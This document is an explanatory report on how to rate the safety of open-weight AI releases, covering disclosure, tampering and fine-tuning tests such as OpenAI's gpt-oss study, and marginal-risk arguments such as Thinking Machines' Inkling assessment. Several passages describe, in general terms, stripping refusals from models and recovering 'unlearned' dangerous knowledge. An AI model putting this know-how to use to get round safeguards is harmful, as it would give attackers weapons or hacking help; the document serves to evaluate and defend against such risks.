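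The argument is weakest on fixing faults. White and colleagues cite the XZ attack of 2024, in which someone hid malicious code in a widely used compression tool, as a success for open-source software because the community found and publicly reported it. But a developer can't patch downloaded weights the way it could patch software, and if it learns of dangerous material in its training data, it may have to retrain the model. Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards can also help people exploit it.

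Scrutiny may still improve the next model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse noticed that makers of image generators restricted harmful uses in their licences more often than makers of text generators did. They suggested that the LAION audits might have made the image developers more careful, or that the difference might arise because copyright violations are easier to prove with images. This is too little evidence to justify safety credit for openness in general. Raters can instead give credit when a particular disclosure lets outsiders check a safety claim, and more credit if the developer corrects a fault they find.

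### Disclosures that help a safety rater

A description of the training data can support a claim about data filtering at evidence level 2 if it covers what the developer removed and how. Meta's reference to "publicly available sources" gives a rater nothing to check. Publishing the data lets outsiders search it themselves, which could raise the claim to level 3.

Evaluation results help when outsiders can repeat the test. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for this, and that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model was trained on the questions in a safety test, it may refuse those but still answer similar ones, so a good score could be misleading.

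Intermediate checkpoints are especially informative. A researcher can compare a checkpoint from before safety training with the final model to estimate how much dangerous ability the refusals conceal. Checkpoints from successive stages can show when an ability appeared, which helps in judging whether data filtering worked. But a public checkpoint without safety training also means an attacker doesn't have to remove it. For a very capable model, a rater should accept private access for outside evaluators instead, even though White and colleagues require public checkpoints for their top class.

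The amount of computing used in training is worth disclosing because it affects whether the European exemption applies. Other disclosures, such as supporting software libraries and a permissive licence, matter to users but reveal little about safety. Sample outputs are weak evidence because the developer chooses them. Tables of capability scores in a launch announcement are also weak evidence, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticise them for leaving ample room for cherry-picking.

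### A fully open weak model and a weights-only frontier model

Olmo 3 7B Think has 7 billion parameters, and its developer has published the data and the training code. Moonshot has disclosed neither the training datasets nor the methods for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The British and American tests showed that Kimi K3 is also good at hacking.

Olmo is almost certainly a less dangerous release than Kimi K3, because it can do much less. A rater who treated openness as safety would also put Olmo far ahead, but for the wrong reason. Olmo would be no more dangerous if its developer had kept the data secret. If Moonshot published all of Kimi K3's data and code, outsiders could check far more of the company's claims, but the model would be just as good at hacking, and other developers would find it easier to build something similar.

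Raters should therefore score each release separately for disclosure and for safety, and adjust the weights to the model's capability. Olmo earns high marks for disclosure, and a rater can reasonably ask for only brief testing for dangerous abilities. Kimi K3's low marks for disclosure should count heavily, because much more depends on what its training data contained and how Moonshot tested it.

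## Testing the model after adversarial fine-tuning

Testing a model only in the form its developer plans to publish gives a lower bound on the danger of releasing it, and the actual danger could be much greater. If the model refuses a thousand dangerous requests, testers have learned only that those requests fail. Someone else may find wording that works, and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

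Trying more prompts doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can try them all. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They suggest testing how language models behave under tampering, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the load they expect.

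"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" reports attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, each trained to "unlearn" biology that might help someone make a weapon. Five of the attacks changed only the model's input, and six tampered with its weights or internal activity. A multiple-choice exam, on which guessing scores about 25%, measured how much knowledge came back. The original model scored 70%, and one of the unlearned versions scored 24%. The best input attack raised that version's score to 38%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. The tampering was too brief to teach the model much biology, so the unlearned version had probably retained most of the knowledge.

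On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best input attack. It also did at least as well as a private attack from AISI on 60 of the 65. A tampering test therefore has a good chance of recovering at least as much as input attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The fine-tuning also took less computing than the leading input attacks. However, all 65 versions came from one small model, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger ones.

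A tampering test gives only a lower bound on what a modified model could do, because another attacker might train the model better, but that bound is higher than the one from testing the original model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nonetheless recommends treating the test as a necessary step before any open-weight release. Publishing the weights lets other people make many modified versions of the model, which a test of the original doesn't cover.

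### Removing refusals and adding ability

Some adversarial fine-tuning only removes refusals. Testers can use the resulting helpful-only variant, which complies with every request, to measure the knowledge the model already had. An attacker can also train the model in the dangerous subject itself, for example by rewarding it for solving hacking puzzles. A developer that tests only with refusals removed will miss whatever this training could add.

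A higher score after training does not show whether the model became more reliable at things it could already do or gained new abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first "elicitation" and the second "creation". The difference affects who could cause harm, because eliciting a hidden ability often takes few resources, while creating a new one usually takes data, skill and money. A rater should therefore look for separate results from the helpful-only variant and from the version given extra training in the subject.

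### How the gap grows with size

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured the capabilities that a model's refusals hide. They published software that strips a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. The team used it on two model families, Meta's Llama 3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion).

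A direct test would ask dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. No public test of that kind existed, and publishing one would itself be risky. The researchers instead measured how often a model complied with dangerous requests and how accurately it answered harmless questions on related knowledge. They then multiplied the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

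The safety gap is the difference between this figure with safeguards removed and with safeguards intact. On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95%. If those compliance rates applied at both sizes, the gap would be:

- smallest model: 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.50
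- largest model: 0.85 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.77

With safeguards intact, the measure stayed below 0.05 for most Llama models, regardless of size. Someone who tested only the released models would have concluded that the larger ones were no more dangerous than the smaller ones. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which suggests that safety training had taught the models to withhold knowledge but had not erased any of it.

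The formula probably understates how fast the danger grows. The exam offers four choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The largest Llama model scored 60 points above that level, twice the smallest one's 30.

Removing a model's safeguards is of little use to an attacker if it ruins the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against tampering, therefore counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps its general ability. Dombrowski and colleagues tested general ability with trivia questions. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A method that edits the weights without training caused almost no loss. A developer that tries only one method could therefore judge a model robust when another method would remove its safeguards with less damage.

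The study covers only two model families, and the researchers could use only fine-tuning on the 405-billion-parameter model because of its size. Answering harmless questions well is also weaker evidence of danger than giving useful help with a weapon. Most importantly, the toolkit removes refusals but does not train models in dangerous subjects, so the results exclude any capabilities an attacker could add through such training.

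### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried both kinds of training before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues used the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion parameters, and focused on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether its models could speed up AI research, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and they doubted that modest extra training would change this.

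The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for the behaviour its trainers want. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero while preserving general ability. For biology, they also trained the model on expert material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text.

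The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only variant of o3. They used specially worded prompts, rather than fine-tuning, to get around the open models' refusals. The table gives the fine-tuned gpt-oss's results on OpenAI's four biology tests.

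| Test | Expert baseline | Against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (what practitioners know but rarely write down) | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
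| TroubleshootingBench (fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The long-form questions show the weakness of testing only the released model. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The fine-tuned version's one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to mean much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which uses a slightly later version of the model, puts o3 first on that test as well.

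SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Training on cybersecurity had much less effect. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but the change was within the margin of error, and OpenAI reported that it remained three percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

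Wallace and colleagues found that the original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The browser helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers also tried other training and sampling methods, none of which added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

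### Whether the result supported the release

OpenAI compared these results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

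Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. When METR asked for clear criteria for the High level, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not reveal them. The published argument depends instead on gpt-oss generally doing no better than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High.

That argument holds only if the earlier judgement of o3, which METR described as close to the threshold, was right. In OpenAI's earlier measurements, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so the judgement depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. Outside reviewers recommended removing ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying it provided a unique signal, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short of the experts. The second test makes the conclusion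 more credible, but a rater still has to trust that the threshold is in the right place.

The outside reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. It declined to repeat every test with a method that makes several attempts and selects the best, because it expected little gain.

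METR's recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and the early results it received came from a different model, o4-mini. It also signed a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication, and it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR's review is good evidence that OpenAI took the method seriously, but much weaker evidence for the results, which METR did not reproduce.

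Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their training data were limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were basic. They did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error several points wide.

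The comparison with other open models is probably biased against gpt-oss, since only gpt-oss got the extra training. Fine-tuning the others might have raised their scores too, which strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little to what was already available in August 2025. The comparison doesn't show how a newer and more capable model would respond to the same training.

### How strong the simulated attacker should be

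A test result means little unless readers know what kind of attacker the tester was imitating. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers use six attributes to describe the attacker before they start testing. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and the table shows the lowest and highest.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
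|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Prior knowledge of the dangerous subject | None | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
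| Time | Under a day | More than six months |

Describing attackers by separate attributes helps because two attackers who both seem "moderately skilled" overall may need different things from a model. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology researcher with a university laboratory, little money and only basic experience with AI. This person already knows the biology, so the relevant test is whether the model helps with planning and logistics. Another is a group of five criminals who are good with computers but know little about their target, so it matters more whether the model can supply that knowledge.

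Developers rarely describe attackers in this much detail. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Some policies did not describe an attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing on the subject.

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker falls in the $1 million to $10 million tier, where Zhang places large-scale malicious fine-tuning. That is far more than most terrorists have spent. Zhang cites a study of 40 plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. A test that assumes a seven-figure budget is therefore demanding enough for most attackers, but not for the richest.

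Another reason to test with a generous budget is that the person who misuses a model may not be the person who modified it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. This limits misuse less once someone else has removed them and published the result, as people have with many open models. The modification may also be innocent. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own research and then releases the weights. OpenAI's study did not cover attackers who build on such work.

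If a model stays below a dangerous level after a million-dollar effort, developers can be fairly confident that cheaper versions of the same attack would fail too. If it crosses the level, they need to know how little money would have been enough. The most informative test would therefore report results at several budgets, which should cover running the model as well as training it. Zhang cites work by AISI in which models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when they could generate more text, so tests that limit text generation to save money will underestimate a well-funded attacker.

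### Gains that come after release

Even a good test only measures what a model can do with the tools available at the time. Much of what an AI agent can do depends on its harness, the software that lets it run programs, search the web and keep track of a long task. Harnesses keep improving, and people can attach new ones to old weights.

Open weights may make this problem worse, because downloaders can also retrain the model to use the new harness. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models trained with a better harness from the start to models given the harness only after training. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored more than 20 percentage points higher when trained with the harness. For a smaller Qwen model, retraining with a fifth of the original training budget recovered part of the difference. These models are small, so the numbers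 may not apply to the largest ones, but they suggest that testing an unchanged model with a new harness can underestimate what a determined downloader could achieve.

OpenAI acknowledged that its cyber results were probably lower bounds for this reason. A developer cannot test tools that nobody has invented, but it can leave a safety margin. Suppose it withholds any model that scores 60% or more on a certain test. A fine-tuned model that scores 58% would qualify for release, but a slightly better harness could raise its score to 60%. A score of 35% leaves much more room for error.

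*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they allow for future improvements in tools. It gave one framework 25% because the company said only that it would "incorporate this uncertainty" into its assessments. To score higher, the company would have had to state its safety margin or forecast how quickly tools would improve. A rater of open-weight releases can ask for the same. A promise to retest later deserves less credit for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if the new result is bad. The developer can still use the result to warn defenders and inform the next release.

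### What deserves credit

A developer that wants to publish a model has a reason not to try too hard to make it dangerous. If fine-tuning fails to make the model dangerous, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have done a poor job. The details in the table below help a rater tell which.

| What to check | Deserves credit | Falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Budget, skills, data and time stated | "Extensive testing" with no figures |
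| Tools | Browser, code execution and repeated attempts allowed where relevant | Chat only, for a model that can act as an agent |
| Training | Refusal removal and training in the subject, reported separately | Refusal removal alone, for a highly capable model |
| Baselines | Results for the shipped model, rival models and human experts | One score with nothing to compare it to |
| Negative results | Several methods tried, with reasons for their failure | One failed attempt presented as proof of safety |
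| Outside review | Named reviewers, what they saw and which advice the developer rejected | An unexplained reference to outside experts |

Since such tests are rare, a serious attempt deserves credit even if it doesn't meet all of these criteria. Removing refusals and running a few standard tests may be enough for a small model with little knowledge of dangerous subjects. If a model's abilities in hacking or biology are near the frontier, a rater should expect testing to also include fine-tuning the model on that subject.

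The evidence levels apply to this practice as follows:

- **Level 0:** the developer does not mention testing a modified version of the model.
- **Level 1:** it says that it did such a test and found the risk acceptable, but gives no method or results.
- **Level 2:** it publishes the kind of attacker, the general form of the training, the tests and the scores.
- **Level 3:** outsiders have repeated the fine-tuning or tested the fine-tuned model themselves, and have reported what they found.

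Level 2 should not require developers to publish full details of their adversarial fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private, since full details could help attackers. Developers can give those details to outside reviewers in confidence.

The gpt-oss study's cyber results are at level 2. Its biology results arguably reach level 3 because SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model, although OpenAI engaged SecureBio, did the fine-tuning itself and reported the findings. OpenAI has not published the High threshold, so the claim that the model remained below it is at level 1 in that respect.

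If a developer published a rigorous test showing that fine-tuning made its model dangerous, but released the weights anyway, it would score well for testing and badly for acting on the result.

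## Assessing the risk a release adds to what is already available

Testing a fine-tuned model shows roughly what people could do with the released weights, but they might be able to do the same things without them. Marginal risk is the danger that the release adds to what was already possible. A model's ability to explain how to pick a lock adds almost no risk, because books and videos already explain it.

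Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, partly because total risk is so hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so nobody can reliably estimate how likely a model is to cause one. Comparing two models is easier, but the comparison can mislead if the developer skips a step or picks a convenient baseline.

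### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. An assessor goes through them separately for each kind of misuse:

1. **Threat:** who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how
2. **Existing risk:** how much harm of this kind happens without open models
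3. **Existing defences:** what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws
4. **Evidence of marginal risk:** what the model adds to the existing risk, and whether the existing defences would cope
5. **Ease of defence:** how readily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps using the same models
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** what the conclusion depends on

When these steps were applied to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, only the study of child sexual abuse material covered them all. A 2023 study of biological weapons, for example, clearly described the threat that people without training might obtain a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. But it did not analyse how someone might attempt this without AI, or compare the model's help with what was already on the internet.

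Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study may still reach the right conclusion. They chose only one study for each kind of misuse, so the scores are weak evidence about the research as a whole. Several co-authors worked for organisations that release or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. This is a reason to check their judgements, but the six steps are just as useful to someone who thinks a release is dangerous.

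The steps gave different results in the two cases they examined. For software that finds security flaws automatically, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had good tools for this, there was no evidence that anyone had used an open model successfully, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but people could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and pass it to others who had no special skills. Victims had already suffered real harm, and the models ran on an ordinary laptop.

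In their 2024 judgement on security flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network, so a rater should not rely on that judgement today. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh the benefits against the risk and covers only harms people have already thought of.

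### How the baseline changes the answer

Marginal risk depends on what the assessor compares the model with. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reported to the president on open weights in 2024, defined it relative to closed models or other technologies. Thinking Machines, whose Inkling model is the main case below, compared its model with existing open ones.

Suppose volunteers try a harmless task that resembles a step in making a weapon. They succeed 50% of the time with help from a new open-weight model that no longer refuses requests. The table shows invented results for the same volunteers with other kinds of help.

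| Baseline | Success rate | What the new model appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and a search engine | 20% | 30 points |
| Best existing open model, refusals removed | 45% | 5 points |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards working | 25% | 25 points |
| Helpful-only variant of that closed model | 70% | Nothing; it is 20 points worse |

All four comparisons could be accurate, and a developer who reported only the second or fourth would make the release look almost harmless.

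Comparison with a no-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has increased the danger. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those results apply only to the models of the time. The baseline changes little, so a model that would have passed in 2024 would still pass now, but a more capable one may fail.

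Comparing the model with existing open models shows only what will change when these weights become public. Existing open models are the most relevant baseline for deciding on a single release, but the weakness of this baseline is that each new release raises it.

A closed model is easy to misuse as a baseline because it scores very differently with and without its safeguards. Customers get the version with safeguards, and only the developer and its chosen testers can use the helpful-only version. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3 in biology, so the result could not show what gpt-oss would add for an ordinary customer. The safeguarded version is the better baseline for marginal risk, but testers have to try seriously to get past the safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people have found ways around their protections. NTIA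 was unsure how well different safeguards worked, but thought that those available only to closed models might add significant protection.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, bases the amount of testing a release needs on how the model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them get the most intensive testing, and those well below get a lighter check. This could be too lenient, because a model might trail the best closed models by several months and still be far more capable than anything people can already download.

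Companies have not agreed on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its members' policies in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. It reported that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta looked for outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not achieve. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) found that developers' policies did not consistently specify a baseline. A rater can learn very little from a claim of "no significant marginal risk" that doesn't name one.

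### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, its first open model, which has 975 billion parameters. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed two weeks later. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither model was among the most capable at the frontier, so the company mainly considered whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

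The company's own tests had three parts. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured both what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a wide range of harmful requests, including some that had the model use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three, the company reported results in line with other open-weight models.

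Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tried to get the model to break Thinking Machines' rules, while Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Thinking Machines reports all their findings in one sentence, which says that the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, where relevant, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models. It does not say which testers made which finding, even though only the finding about abilities helps to show that the weights are safe to publish.

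Finally, the company fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and repeated its weapons and hacking tests on them. It found that the variants gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. It does not mention training the variants further in biology or hacking, so the result does not cover capabilities an attacker could add through such training.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, but published few numbers to support this. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) compares Inkling with five open models and three closed ones on more than 20 tests of general ability. For safety, it gives scores on two tests of how the models handle harmful requests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. Inkling did well on FORTRESS, scoring 78% on the adversarial prompts, while the other open models scored between 36% and 78%. But Thinking Machines warns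 that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. The card gives no scores for weapons or hacking, either for Inkling or for the models it is said to resemble. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about new models, called the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

The conclusion is still plausible for hacking. GLM-5.2 was already available and did well in AISI's hacking tests. In the model card, it scores 83% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, while Inkling scores 64%.

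Scores on general tests are weaker evidence about biology. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents in the training data rather than from general reasoning. If so, a model could score below GLM-5.2 on every general test and still contain more information about pathogens.

The claim that Inkling adds no material risk is at level 1 on the evidence scale. The company has outlined its methods, but a rater also needs the results. Naming the testers helps, because a rater can ask FAR.AI what it found.

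### Whether a comparable model makes a release harmless

Thinking Machines relied partly on an argument that almost any developer could use: comparable models are already downloadable, so another one adds little. The argument has four premises:

1. Existing open models are at least as capable in the dangerous subject.
2. People who would misuse the new model could find and use the existing ones just as easily.
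3. Combining the new model with existing ones gives these people no extra help.
4. Defenders have adapted to models this capable.

The first premise requires a fair comparison. Williams and colleagues warn that companies know little about their competitors' models and may rely on public claims that exaggerate performance. This is a good objection when the competitor's model is closed, but a developer comparing two open-weight models can download the other one, remove refusals from both in the same way and run the same tests. The developer will overstate the risk its release adds if it leaves the other model's refusals in place, and understate that risk if it copies an inflated score from a competitor's announcement.

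Average scores can also hide important differences between models. A new model and one already available might both score 50% in biology overall, while only the new one can reliably find out why an experiment failed. If most people give up at that step, releasing the new model adds a great deal of risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls such abilities bottlenecks and recommends paying particular attention to them.

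Ease of use can matter as much as ability, as the fake sexual images showed. The two Inkling models score 40 and 41 on the same index of general ability but need very different hardware. In compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) puts the smaller model's requirement at 180 gigabytes, which a single top-end chip can provide. An assessment that considered only ability would miss this drop in hardware requirements. In this case the drop probably made little difference, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, another open model, is almost the same size as Inkling-Small and has the same index score.

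People must also know that the existing model can help them. Williams and colleagues suggest that someone planning harm might use a famous model rather than a more dangerous one they have never heard of. Their paper is about companies that weaken safeguards because a competitor has done so, but the point applies equally to published weights. A well-documented release from a well-known company, supported by popular software, could reach people who would never find an obscure model.

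They consider the third premise unlikely to hold, citing research in which people misused combinations of models that were each safe alone. One model might be better at planning and another at writing code. A rater can't expect a developer to test every combination, but can reasonably ask about any ability in which the new model is clearly ahead of other open models. For Inkling, that might be audio, since it beat MiMo V2.5, the only other open model with audio scores in either card, on all three audio tests.

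On the fourth premise, Thinking Machines says that defenders are "already contending with models at or above this level", but this doesn't show that they have adapted. GLM-5.2 had been public for only about a month when Inkling came out, and many organisations take longer than that to fix known flaws. Better evidence would include how quickly organisations were patching their systems, or how many companies that make DNA to order were screening those orders.

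If the first three premises held perfectly, the new model would only replace one that people already had, and the fourth premise would hardly matter. In practice, some people will find the new model easier to get or more useful, and how much harm they can do depends on the defences.

The argument also works better for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Someone planning an attack may need only one suitable model, but a model that gives bad medical advice can harm each additional person who uses it. An equally bad existing model is therefore no defence unless the new users would otherwise have used it.

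Some people reject the whole approach. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, describes a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The post argues that the existence of an equally careless laboratory nearby would not make this acceptable. A second laboratory would raise the monthly chance to about 2%, since 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. A second identical open model would add much less risk than that, because most people who would misuse it already have the first. The analogy is therefore a poor guide to added risk, but the post makes a fair point about responsibility. Williams and colleagues mention that some courts hold every employer liable when a worker has breathed asbestos at several mines, even if no single employer could have prevented the disease. Low marginal risk is a good reason to think that withholding a model would achieve little, but it does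 not make the model safe.

### How small increases add up

A rule based only on marginal risk can permit a large increase in danger through a series of small steps. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of dangerous ability, and developers agree never to release a model that beats the best available one by more than 5 points. If each developer goes up to the limit, the best available score rises by 5 points with every release.

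| Release | Score | Above the previous best | Above the original 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second | 50% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third | 55% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth | 60% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Fifth | 65% | 5 points | 25 points |
| Sixth | 70% | 5 points | 30 points |

After six releases, the best open model scores 70%, and no developer has broken the rule. If the developers had also agreed on a cap of 15 points above the original baseline, the third release would have just stayed within it and the fourth would have exceeded it.

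One careless developer can make this happen much faster. If someone ignores the rule and releases a model that scores 65% straight after the first one, the rule then allows everyone else to go up to 70%. Measurement error also weakens the rule. If a test is accurate only to within 5 points, a developer can't reliably tell a permitted increase from one twice as large.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the warning that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and accepts that it is a problem, even though some of its member companies use marginal risk in their own policies.

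The Forum also explains why companies are reluctant to adopt a fixed baseline. A company that kept to one could fall behind less careful competitors. More importantly, the world changes independently of the model. If most organisations now patch flaws within days, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test may do less damage than one that scored 50% two years ago. A cap based on the old conditions would then block a release needlessly.

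This is a good argument for revising the cap, but not for abandoning it. Suppose defenders show that a model scoring 60% can now do no more harm than one scoring 55% could when the developers set the cap. The developers could then raise the cap from 55% to 60%, which would allow the fourth release and still block the fifth. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly makes the threshold depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm, and recommends periodic reviews of how far capabilities have risen across releases. Defences can also get worse, in which case the cap should fall. A rater should not raise the cap without published evidence that defences have improved.

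### Quality marks for a published assessment

A developer's assessment of marginal risk deserves more credit the more of the following it contains:

- **Named and dated baselines.** The developer compares the model with the best open model available at release and with a fixed earlier baseline, such as people without AI. If it adds a closed model, it states whether the safeguards were on.
- **Scores on dangerous abilities.** General ability and refusal rates are poor substitutes. Publishing the scores need not mean publishing the questions.
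- **Equal treatment.** Every open model in the comparison gets the same tools, the same number of attempts and the same removal of refusals.
- **Results with and without safeguards.** *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) argues that companies should report both. For open weights, the result without safeguards matters more.
- **A definition of "material".** The developer decides how large an increase would stop the release before it sees the results, and publishes the figure.
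- **Ease of use.** The assessment covers the cost and skill needed to run the model, as well as any ability that other open models lack.
- **Evidence about defences.** A claim that defenders have adapted comes with measurements.
- **The total increase.** The developer reports how far the best open model's score has risen since the fixed baseline, including the rise from this release.
- **Conditions for a new assessment.** The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends testing again after any material change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

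A small model that is clearly weaker than several existing ones needs only a brief assessment, perhaps a named competitor and a few scores. A full assessment is appropriate for a model that might become the most capable open model in a dangerous subject, because the next developer will probably use that model as the baseline.

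## Capability thresholds for withholding weights

A withholding threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to keep a model's weights private or delay publishing them. For example, a developer might promise not to publish any model that can break into a defended company network on its own. Such a threshold guards against a developer assessing a model's dangers thoroughly and then publishing the weights regardless of the results.

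Many company thresholds only require the company to add safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model reached "high risk" before safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released the model.

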